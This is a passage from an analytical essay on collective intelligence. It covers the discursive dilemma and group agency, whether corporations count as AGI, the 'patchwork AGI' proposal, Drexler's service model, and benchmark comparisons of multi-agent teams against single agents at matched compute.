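- Anonymity: it makes no difference which members hold which views.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on each proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

According to the theorem, no rule satisfies all of this for a group of two or more people who must judge two independent propositions, their conjunction and its negation. For three people, the judges' own case proves this. Call the premises P and Q. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with equal support get the same verdict, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a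 contradiction. If the court rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "both P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it has rejected. The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it also applies to rules that require two-thirds or unanimity.

Groups can be consistent, but they have to give something up. A company can let its directors settle conflicts, which violates anonymity. A court can give the premises priority over the conclusion, which violates systematicity. A group can also wait for its members' views to converge, or decide only the questions on which nearly everyone agrees. For the three questions above, guaranteeing consistency would require a majority of more than two-thirds on each. With three judges that means unanimity, so this court would decide none of them.

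So a group that reaches a verdict on every question and stays consistent must sometimes overrule its own majority. The majority views in the table can't all be true, so the court can keep at most two of them. A group that reasons from its premises can even adopt a conclusion that none of its members holds. List and Pettit imagine three employees who will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every premise has a majority and the group will approve it. The problem gets worse over time because earlier decisions bind later ones. A party that voted for lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June can't treat September's vote on other spending as a fresh question.

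To learn what such a group thinks about a question, one has to know its procedures and its record as well as its members' views. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls some groups literal agents, with beliefs and aims that they act on. He argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that this gives us provisional grounds for believing that they are. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street are not an agent, and neither are workers who merely strike together.

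The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because a sceptic can accept the proof and still say that the court is three people following a procedure. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the standard example of a collective agent, but also describes an older view that a collective has only the summed agency of its members. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals: Do Groups Really Exist?*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's philosophical account with one based on Michael Tomasello's experimental research into how people came to cooperate. Even if List is right, his conditions are modest enough for many animals and robots to meet, so a group agent might have no general intelligence.

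### Were companies the first AGIs?

Large companies, however, seem to have general ability. Between them, the staff of a big manufacturer can design an engine, fight a lawsuit, write an advertisement and run a canteen, which is more than any one person can do well. If a whole organisation can count as AGI, the only reason to exclude such a company from a century ago seems to be the word "artificial".

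Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argued that corporations already are artificial intelligent agents. The state creates them through a legal agreement, and they have goals, make plans and act on them. They are also distinct from the people who run them, since Apple was able to fire Steve Jobs. List goes nearly as far, suggesting that group agency can be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adds that a definition of AI should focus on what a system can do, not on the technology that does it. On that view, a company could still qualify even though its technology consists largely of employees.

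Kuipers doesn't apply the generous boundary consistently. He says that most of a corporation's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members, and he counts it as the corporation's knowledge. But he denies that a corporation has imagination, and his example of imagination is Jobs's gift for picturing products that didn't yet exist. It isn't clear why an accountant's knowledge would belong to Apple but Jobs's imagination wouldn't.

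One could accept that companies are AGIs. This is coherent, but it would mean that AGI arrived long before computers, and that "Is this new system an AGI?" is no longer a question about what anyone has built. Requiring the whole to act as a single agent doesn't help exclude companies, because a well-run company may pass that test more easily than a loose collection of AI agents. The more promising replies are based on what the people contribute.

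### A firm of 100 people and one model

Suppose a firm of 100 people can do 50 kinds of work to a professional standard. It adds one model in a good harness, and the number rises to 52. Someone then tests the model alone, giving it each task with the relevant files, and finds it can do 30 of the 52.

One reply to the objection is to count only the work that the firm's artificial parts can do by themselves. The firm then gets credit for 30 kinds of work. Before the model arrived, it would have got credit for hardly any, since its payroll software and filing cabinets could do little alone. This rule excludes the companies of a century ago, but it has trouble with mixed work. The model alone can do 30 kinds of work, while adding it to the staff let the firm do two new kinds, and both are reasonable measures of what the model contributes. The two new kinds need people and the model together,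 so the rule leaves them out.

We also have to decide what counts as an artificial part. The firm's files contain years of work by its staff, and a system that copied out old reports would get credit for that work, much as ARC Prize's replay "harness" did for human players' moves. The firm's rules and procedures are artificial too, though an inventory of parts can easily miss how they organise the firm. In List and Pettit's court, the procedure for combining votes makes the verdict the court's own, but it can't produce a verdict without judges.

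The other reply is to remove the people and see what the organisation can still do. If all 100 left on a Friday and customers kept writing in, the firm as it was before the model would do essentially nothing on Monday. The firm with the model might complete 12 kinds of work instead of 30, because the other 18 depended on somebody noticing that the work needed doing or saying which of two conflicting files was current. The removal test therefore shows whether what remains can run itself, which the inventory did not show.

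This is compatible with Clark and Chalmers, though it may seem to reverse their argument. They treat a drop in performance as a sign that the removed thing was part of the thinking system. The collapse on Monday suggests that the 100 people were part of whatever general intelligence the firm had, and so that intelligence wasn't artificial.

A separate question is how much a system must still be able to do without its people. Genewein and colleagues consider but reject defining superintelligence as a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They reject it partly because it sets the bar so high and partly because people would still be needed to get useful results from the system. The firm falls far short of that standard, with 12 kinds of work without its people against 52 with them. But the standard is wrong for AGI, because most definitions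 compare AGI with one person. A capable adult left alone in the same empty office might manage 15 kinds of work, not many more than the model's 12, although 50 kinds of office work are only a small part of what people can do.

The test also needs a rule about which people to remove. Electricians should stay, because a model that stops when the power fails hasn't been shown to lack intelligence, any more than a mathematician who stops working during a famine. Customers should stay for a similar reason. If Searle's man left the room, the answers would stop, but he contributes no knowledge of Chinese, and a machine that matched shapes could do his job. An employee who approves everything the model sends is in much the same position. It would be fairer to replace such people with a simple mechanism than to leave a gap, and to count as a loss only what the mechanism can't do. But an employee who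 rejects one draft in twenty, and is usually right to, is doing some of the firm's thinking.

The result will also depend on how long the people stay away. In the first week the model can work from the files they left. After a year the tax rules have changed and two suppliers have closed, so some of the 12 kinds of work will have gone wrong unless the system has learned about these changes on its own.

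If a firm has only one model, whatever the firm can still do after its people are removed is the work of that model and its harness. Such a firm cannot be an example of patchwork AGI, however well it performs. An example would need something like 100 narrow models, each able to do at most three of the 52 kinds of work, in an office that could still do 30 or 40 of them after every person had left. The ability would then belong to the organisation, and it would be artificial because no people would contribute to it. Lawyers have begun to think about the form such an office might take. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an "A-corp", a corporate entity made up of AIs, with some acting as managers and others as employees, which would have no human staff to remove.

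## The proposal that AGI will arise from many limited agents

Some researchers think the first AGI may arise as a patchwork, like the imagined office of 100 narrow models. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for this in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their main concern is safety. Developers test and correct models one at a time, so a network that became generally capable without anyone planning it might go unrecognised for a while.

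### From uneven skills to general ability

Tomašev and colleagues don't number their premises, but their argument comes to this:

1. Today's agents are good at some tasks and poor at others, and different agents have different strengths.
2. For most tasks, a cheap specialist is a better buy than the most capable general model, so there will be many specialists.
3. Agents can pass a task, or part of one, to whichever agent has the right skill or tool.
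4. Common protocols make this easy, even between agents from different companies.
5. The network as a whole can therefore come to do everything people routinely do, although no agent in it can.

Models' abilities are visibly uneven. The same model can reason like someone with a PhD on a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues also noted that most models failed at software tasks that take people more than about three hours. Models have since gone well past that limit, but the argument depends only on their abilities remaining uneven. Harnesses add to the unevenness, because software that makes an agent follow one field's procedures can make it worse at work in other fields.

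The premise about cost is also plausible. Suppose a large model costs 50 cents per invoice and gets one in 1,000 wrong, while a small one costs one cent and gets two in 1,000 wrong. If each mistake costs $20 to fix, the total cost per invoice is 52 cents for the large model and 5 cents for the small one, so a company with a million invoices will choose the small one. But the premise only predicts what companies will buy. A single model could be fully general and still too expensive for invoices, so the premise gives little reason to think a network will reach AGI first.

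Tomašev and colleagues illustrate delegation with four agents that produce a financial report. One takes the request and coordinates the others. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results. They say the system can do financial analysis, although none of the four agents can. That is true as described, but the agents may lack only tools. If all four run on the same model, the coordinator could write the report alone if it had a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code. The other three agents would have contributed only access to tools, which is a much weaker reason to credit the network with intelligence than a difference in skill would be.

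The protocols are shared formats through which agents exchange messages and use tools, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think their spread may matter as much as the skills of individual agents. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. If it becomes nearly free, the network's complexity could grow faster than its safety measures. Chopra (2025) goes further, arguing that the future of AI depends on finding the right protocols rather than on making individual agents as intelligent as possible.

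The last step doesn't follow from these premises alone. Delegation lets agents use each other's skills, but it can't supply a skill that they all lack. If no agent stores lasting memories, for example, passing a task around the network won't help unless the agents keep shared records. The network also needs a way to split unfamiliar work into parts that suit the available specialists, and to detect when the combined result is wrong. An agent that could do this for any task might already be close to general itself. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a network may not need a central coordinator, because agents could find each other's skills in directories and buy them in a market. A market does spread the work of coordination across agents, but each buyer still has to know which skills a task requires.

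### AGI as a state of affairs

Tomašev and colleagues call AGI in this form a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. Full employment is a similar case, because it describes a whole economy and not any firm or worker in it. They have in mind a mature, decentralised economy of agents that finds and meets people's needs more efficiently than any central model could.

If AGI arises from many limited agents, nobody could detect it by testing one model. The proposed test is whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Other proposed measures are how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. General ability might build up gradually as agents gain skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a much better way of distributing tasks.

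However, the phrase "state of affairs" fits only part of their proposal. They also expect some agents to form group agents with their own aims, as people do in companies, and a group agent is surely an entity. The phrase better describes a market of agents.

Their statements about the role of people are harder to reconcile. In the economy they describe, the main human role is "orchestration and verification". They later consider the objection that human help makes patchwork AGI trivially easy to achieve. They answer that a network still qualifies, in a weaker sense, if it hires people only for narrow or physical tasks and is solely responsible for setting the objectives and coordinating the work. An economy in which people do the orchestrating fails that condition. A network that meets it is also much closer to a single actor than the phrase "state of affairs" suggests.

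### Services, modules and collectives

The general idea is old. In *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, Ananthaswamy (2026) recalls *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky describes a mind as made of many small processes, each doing something simple "that needs no mind or thought at all". Minsky insisted on mindless parts because it would be circular to explain intelligence using parts that are already intelligent.

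A closer precedent is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposes a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI services can together do any task. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers a bounded result in bounded time with bounded resources. Translating a document is a service, but pursuing an open-ended goal for years is not. Complex services combine simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others. Drexler wanted to show that the world could have the full benefits of general AI without building an agent with its own open-ended goals.

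Drexler also addresses the gap in the patchwork argument. One of the system's services is developing new services, so the system can build one when a customer needs something that no existing service covers. Drexler divides this work into tasks such as interpreting the request, suggesting designs, asking for clarification and testing the result. General intelligence then lies in the system's capacity to extend itself. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which restates the model for the era of large language models, describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

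Language models have nevertheless made the picture look dated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Yet Drexler expected the best translation system to draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and to use it only for translating. So a service with a narrow job can have broad knowledge, and many such services could run on one general model.

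Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, separates three arrangements that people easily confuse.

| Arrangement | How the parts learn | Is each part general by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Modules of a single AGI | Together, towards one objective | No |
| Linked services, as in Drexler's model | Separately, on different tasks | No |
| A collective AGI | As individuals, often from the same starting point | Yes |

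Patchwork AGI belongs with the linked services, because its agents have different skills and none is general. Tomašev and colleagues compare it to a company, but a company fits better with the collective, because its employees, like the sailors in Hutchins's navigation team, are already generally intelligent.

One commenter on Ngo's essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and suggested a test in which every cable between two sets of computers is cut to see whether both sides still pursue their goals effectively. A collective would pass easily, but a patchwork might fail if the agents that could read contracts were on one side and those that could pay for things were on the other.

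### Roles and the agents that fill them

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. Their example is a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Institutions can also do things their members don't understand. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't know what the accounting system did for the wider economy, and Evans and colleagues consider the system to have been functionally more intelligent than he was. They think correcting each model through human feedback won't scale to billions of agents, so they want similar structures to keep AI in check. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

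Two of them developed the idea for the DeepMind Institute, which opened in September 2026 as a forum for researchers inside and outside the company (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more than any one model. They locate a network's intelligence in the "embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" around the agents (quoted in Neely, 2026, *Agent networks*). They also hold that how well a role is performed doesn't depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a mixed group fills it. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, agrees about the quality of the work but not about accountability, because a named person still has to answer for the system.

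An institution can retain things such as precedents while its members come and go, but it can fill a role only with someone able to perform it. A court can replace its judge because other people have legal training and an ordinary adult's judgment. It could not appoint an agent that only watches rail fares, however clear the rules were. The argument about roles therefore works best with general agents, so it supports Ngo's collective more than a patchwork. This fits Agüera y Arcas's view, mentioned in the first section, that early language models were already general.

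### The formal argument for specialists

*Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove that a system of specialists beats a single model. Suppose there are K kinds of task, and kind k makes up a share αₖ of the work. A model with weights θ has an average error, or loss, of Lₖ(θ) on kind k. Training one model on everything means choosing weights that minimise the sum of αₖLₖ(θ) over all K kinds. A specialist only has to minimise the loss on its own kind of task.

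A single model has to compromise unless the same weights are best for every kind of task. Liao and colleagues call this the Average Trap. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss is θ² on one task and (θ − 1)² on another, equally common task. Two specialist models with θ set to 0 and 1 would have no loss. A single model does best at θ = 0.5, where its average loss is 0.25. If the loss on the second task is three times as steep, the best compromise moves to 0.75, which raises the loss on the first task. In general, the penalty depends on how far the shared weights are from each specialist's best weights and how sharply loss rises with that distance.

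Their other argument is that specialists need less data. Inputs can vary in D ways, but those for any one task vary in only d ways, with d much smaller than D. Liao and colleagues estimate that a single model's error falls with the number of examples N roughly as N^(−1/D), and that the combined error of K specialists falls as K × N^(−1/d). If D = 10, d = 2 and there are five specialists, then, ignoring the constants, the single model needs 10 billion examples to get the error down to 0.1, while the specialists need 2,500 between them. Liao and colleagues call this an exponential advantage.

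These results rest on strong assumptions: the tasks divide cleanly, each specialist receives inputs already reduced to the few dimensions that matter, and the router, which assigns each input to a specialist, makes almost no mistakes. Liao and colleagues analyse the router separately. When it is a neural network, their bound on its rate of wrong choices grows with the square root of the number of specialists, so with the same training data the bound is five times as large for 100 specialists as for four. A wrong choice also does more harm when the specialists have less in common.

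They then combine the specialists' errors with the router's and conclude that there is an ideal number of agents, above which routing errors outweigh the benefits of specialising. The formula doesn't support this, because K is in the numerator of the specialists' term, which they label as falling when K grows. With d fixed, both terms rise with K, so the bound is lowest with the fewest agents. The conclusion could still be right if a finer division reduces d by making each specialist's job simpler, but the formula doesn't include that effect.

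### One model in every role

A single model can escape the Average Trap if it is large enough. Each specialist in the comparison has a full set of weights, so K specialists have K times as many weights as the single model. If the single model in the example above had two weights and used one for each task, its loss would fall to zero, just like the specialists'. Liao and colleagues themselves assume, in the argument about data, that models are large enough to fit all their training examples. Such a model could fit every task's examples at once, so it would not have to compromise between tasks on the training data.

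Developers already build such models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router inside the network sends each piece of input through a few of many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this design falls under the same part of their theory as a router with separate agents, and they cite the design's success as support. But a mixture of experts is one model with one set of weights, so its success supports specialisation somewhere in the system, which could be inside the model.

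The argument about data has a similar weakness. The slow rate for the single model holds if the examples fill all ten dimensions, but Liao and colleagues assume that every input lies on one of K thin surfaces. A very simple learner could answer each new question by copying the answer to the nearest example it has seen. The examples and questions lie on the same surfaces, so the distances between them depend mostly on d, and the learner gets roughly the specialists' faster rate without anyone telling it which task is which. It would have trouble only where the surfaces come close together, which is where a router would also have trouble.

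Liao and colleagues say that systems of agents can do more than mixtures of experts because agents can take many steps, use tools and work in more complicated arrangements. They also analyse how errors spread through these arrangements. In a chain of ten agents, a mistake by the first is about 38 times as large by the end if each hand-off makes it 50% larger, but it nearly disappears if each hand-off halves it. They therefore recommend critics after long chains and votes before important decisions, and they blame poor arrangements for the failures of many existing multi-agent systems.

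This is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on the agents being different. One model could draft the financial report, criticise it and check the figures, with a new prompt for each role. It may not even need the prompts. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce debates between distinct perspectives within their own reasoning, and that models begin to do this more when training rewards them only for correct answers. By strengthening this back-and-forth, the researchers found that it accounted for some of the models' advantage on hard problems. They take this as evidence that intelligence is social, but it also shows that much of the social interaction can happen within a single model.

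The formal case therefore supports dividing up work much more strongly than it supports dividing it among separate models. Training on many tasks can still make a real model worse at some of them, because its capacity is limited. The proofs don't settle how large that loss is, which is an empirical question.

### Calculators or an archipelago

Even a network that could do every routine task might not count as generally intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", by applying a few compact ideas to many problems. Their main example is the inverse-square law. Someone who understands that gravity weakens with the square of distance can apply the same rule to electric forces and sound. They contrast this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which gain abilities only by adding parts.

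Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would disqualify most human thinking. In a well-known experiment, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and approaching along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version, where nobody told participants that the story was relevant, only three of 15 found the solution.

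Human experts are often no more flexible. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players adapt worse than novices to arbitrary changes in the rules, and in one study expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law. Kilov thinks experts seem flexible mainly because they have met so many situations before. He concludes that AGI could be an archipelago of experts, made up of millions of specialised modules with few connections and no shared principles. He says that if we call human experts intelligent, to be consistent we must also call such a system intelligent.

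Kilov suggests that some celebrated scientists who made one unifying discovery after another may have been lucky, like people who get 15 or more heads in 20 coin tosses. He expects about ten in 10,000 people to do this. The correct figure is about 200, which strengthens his point. Luck could explain why some scientists succeed more often than others, but that would not show that they succeeded by accumulating separate facts. Kilov accepts that the inverse-square law is a case of doing more with less.

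His evidence is enough to show that intelligence doesn't require constant leaps between fields. It is much weaker evidence about general ability, because it concerns how far exceptional skill transfers. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, but they could play the game as soon as someone explained it, which a module that only diagnoses retinal disease could not do. The bridge experts also adapted, though badly. In one experiment, every participant solved the tumour problem when researchers told them to use the fortress story as a hint. To use a hint, the part of a system working on the problem must be able to interpret information held by another part. That would be difficult for modules without shared representations.

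A system of many limited agents could make up for this by building a new module for each new task, as Drexler's services do. The result could count as general under a definition based only on how many tasks a system can do. Under ARC Prize's standard of acquiring skills efficiently, it would matter whether a new module needs ten examples or ten million.

This dispute is also distinct from the choice between one model and many. Kilov describes today's language models as assemblages of specialised patterns, so a single model could be an archipelago. But a network whose agents all run on the same model could share many concepts.

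### The general model and its copies

Much of what a model needs for one task is useful for others. The agent that extracts revenue from company filings and the agent that writes the summary both have to understand English, dates, arithmetic and what companies do. Separate specialists each have to learn all of this, which a general model learns only once. Liao and colleagues allow for such overlap in an appendix. If tasks share 90% of their structure, the Average Trap's penalty falls to a tenth of its full size, and if they share everything it disappears. They stress that specialists keep some advantage as long as the overlap is incomplete. But a small advantage may not outweigh the routing errors, or the information that agents lose when they hand work over.

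Another reason to expect a single system to be more efficient, according to Ngo, is that training parts together makes them fit each other. This is why he thinks a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. Separate agents are also hard to train as a team. When one starts to learn a new skill, it can disrupt the others, and the resulting fall in the team's reward trains it to stop trying the skill. Ngo thinks a collective AGI would have the compensating advantage of flexibility, because it could reorganise itself, just as it is far easier to change how people coordinate than how their brains work.

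So far, events have favoured the view that AGI will be a single model. The two declarations of AGI that AGI Society examined in September 2026 both followed the release of one model, GPT-6 Astra, and neither mentioned a network of specialists. This doesn't refute Tomašev and colleagues, who were describing a future network and warned that people might not notice it. But general models have improved so quickly that combining specialists may add little.

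Copies of one model are an intermediate case, and probably the most practical one. A developer can run a thousand copies of the same weights, each with its own context window, tools and instructions. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a problem and combine the answers. Each copy can do the same when it gets stuck. Tomašev and colleagues also consider copying an advantage, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies also have the same skills, whereas the patchwork argument starts from agents with different skills.

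If one copy is already general, the group is Ngo's collective, and its general ability didn't arise from the organisation. The proposal is more interesting when a model falls short of AGI because it runs out of time or room. Suppose a task requires reading 20 million words of company records and the model can take in only a million at once. Twenty copies could each read a share and send a summary to another copy. Together, they could do what none could do in one pass. But if the model can't read an X-ray, 20 copies can't either, and if it misreads a certain kind of contract, they may all vote for the same wrong reading.

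A group of such copies could be a patchwork AGI without any specialists if limits of time and memory were all that kept the model from being general. But one copy in a good harness might overcome the same limits by reading the records in 20 sittings and keeping notes. Finding out what the team adds would require comparing it with a single copy that has the same tools and the same total compute.

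## Teams of AI agents under test

Many published comparisons give a team of agents far more compute than the single agent it competes with. Five agents that each answer a question and then discuss it make at least ten calls to a model, whereas a single agent can answer in one. The single agent would also improve if it could think for longer or try several times.

### Gains on a larger budget

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, hands parts of it to subagents with their own context windows, and combines what they return. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 models as subagents, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up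 the work and found the names, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

The single agent had far fewer tokens (the fragments into which models split text) to work with. According to Anthropic, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic itself concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. That is still a benefit, since each subagent brings an empty context window, but a single agent with more room might do as well.

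A Harvard project called Economy of Minds tests whether organisation itself can improve a team. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes groups of 10 to 17 agents that bid virtual money for the right to take the next step in a task. Agents earn money when their steps help to finish the task, but those that keep taking useless steps lose it and may have to leave. On a set of maths problems, a team built on the Llama 3.1 model raised its score from 15.9% to 57% over a series of practice problems. A single agent built on the same model scored 51.9%.

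The team's score rose by 41 points, but it began 36 points below that of a single agent of the same kind, so most of the gain only made up for what the agents had lost by being organised as a team. The market's rules do affect how well this team works, since performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market, such as the auction. But the team's final five-point lead over a single agent doesn't come from an equal-budget comparison, which the researchers are still planning.

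In October 2026, Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, compared teams with single agents using newer models. In its *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, both alone and leading up to five subagents at a time. Each application's score is the share of its tests that pass.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score alone | Score as a team | Cost per app alone | Cost per app as a team |
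|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and only the gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Paying for more reasoning also improved Sol's result, raising a single agent to 89.0%. Switching models was better still, since one Opus agent at medium effort did at least as well as Sol's best team for less than half the price. Much of the teams' extra cost came from rereading the specification, because every subagent needs its own copy and the harness resends it with each call.

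Teams can at least save time, though they don't always. At maximum effort, Sol's team finished in 28 minutes instead of 38. But Opus's team took 174 minutes instead of 75, because its lead first wrote an agreement on how the parts would fit together and then delegated the work in successive waves.

### What a debate costs

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) calculates how many independent answers could be generated with the same number of tokens. If five agents debate for two rounds, and each prompt and each answer takes 500 tokens, the ten answers and their prompts take 10,000 tokens. In the second round each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, which adds another 10,000 tokens across the five agents. With the same 20,000 tokens, one agent could answer the question 20 times from scratch,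 and the most common answer could be used.

K agents debating for T rounds use as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the combined tokens in one prompt and answer. The second term grows with the square of the number of agents because each agent reads every other agent's answers.

Debate among AI agents can be less accurate than a majority vote on their initial answers, which also takes much less computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed results from Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of models and tests. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote on the five agents' independent first-round answers 74.7%.

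One explanation is that discussion changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of abandoning it. After one round, a team that starts with 60% of its agents correct rises to 66%, but one that starts at 80% falls to 78%. The turning point is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. This calculation assumes that an agent's chance of switching doesn't depend on how many others agree, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but it shows why debate may help weak agents and harm strong ones.

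Choi's case is fairly typical of the nine studies in the *PACE* audit. Teams beat a single agent's one direct answer in 123 comparisons, but lost that lead in 53 of them when the single agent could answer repeatedly. On average, teams scored about four points lower than a single agent that could answer repeatedly or had a matched budget.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave teams and single agents the same number of thinking tokens to answer multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. In three families of models, the single agent matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. It implies that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence its sender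 had, so a single agent that makes perfect use of all the evidence has at least as much information as a team whose members exchange summaries of it. Real agents don't make perfect use of long texts, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams will become competitive where a single agent handles its context badly.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

These tests mostly concern questions that an agent can answer by thinking. Real tasks often require it to look things up, act and respond to what happens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and organisation on six tests of this kind. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

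- Independent: the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: all the agents discuss the task with one another.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the work, and the others can also talk among themselves.

Kim and colleagues set the same limit on total rounds of reasoning for teams and single agents, so a single agent got more rounds than any one member of a team. This is a much fairer comparison than Anthropic's, but the token budgets still weren't equal. Coordination used extra tokens, and they estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

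The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
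| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tests and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. The small differences on the software and command-line tasks mean little because each combination attempted only 20 problems.

In the planning task, unlike the financial one, some steps have to wait for others. To judge a merger, one agent can read the news while a second reads company filings and a third considers the effect on operations. A single agent working through the same sources in turn covered too few of them. In the planning task, which is set in Minecraft, an agent looks up a recipe, puts materials it already has in place and makes an object. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. But looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two agents only produced messages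 for the third to read.

A statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the results suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This is only a tendency, since some teams gained on the office tasks from a higher starting point, and Sol's team gained from 77.6% in the Vals AI test, though at two and a half times the cost. If it roughly holds, teams will become less useful on any given task as models improve. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

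The financial analysis results are the best evidence here that organising agents into a team can improve performance. A single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, while a centralised team given the same number of rounds succeeded 63.1% of the time. The team was therefore more reliable at a task its members could already sometimes do.

### When agents have different information

A team can have an ability that its members lack only if the members differ in some way that matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a simple version of this for information. If every agent receives the same prompt and none consults an outside source, discussion cannot add information about the answer. It may still help, but only by applying more compute to the information the agents already have.

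A team of agents with different evidence can answer questions that no member could answer alone. Suppose each of three agents sees one card marked 0 or 1, and the question is whether the total is odd. Seeing only one or two cards doesn't help, because the remaining cards could still make the total odd or even. If the agents share what they see, they can answer with certainty. A single agent that could see all three cards would do just as well, but in practice there may be no such agent, because companies keep data from one another and documents can be too long for any context window.

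A team of agents can still fail when its members hold the evidence between them. In one experiment in the *PACE* study, agents built on an open model each held part of the evidence and debated four possible answers. They did worse than random guessing, and worse than in a placebo version in which the content of the messages didn't match the problem. To succeed, agents have to recognise which of their facts matter, pass them on and interpret what they receive.

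Differences in skill raise the same issue, but the experiments provide less evidence about them because most of the teams consisted of one model in several roles. Genewein and colleagues note that human organisations gain both from working in parallel and from having different specialists, but regard it as an open question how much a group of similar language models can gain from specialisation. The successes and failures of teams of copies therefore neither support nor refute the idea of patchwork AGI.

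### Ten steps and a checker

Even a copy of an agent can be useful if it checks the agent's work. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a checker catches and repairs 80% of the errors and leaves correct steps alone, each step ends up wrong only 1% of the time (a fifth of 5%), and the probability of getting all ten right rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

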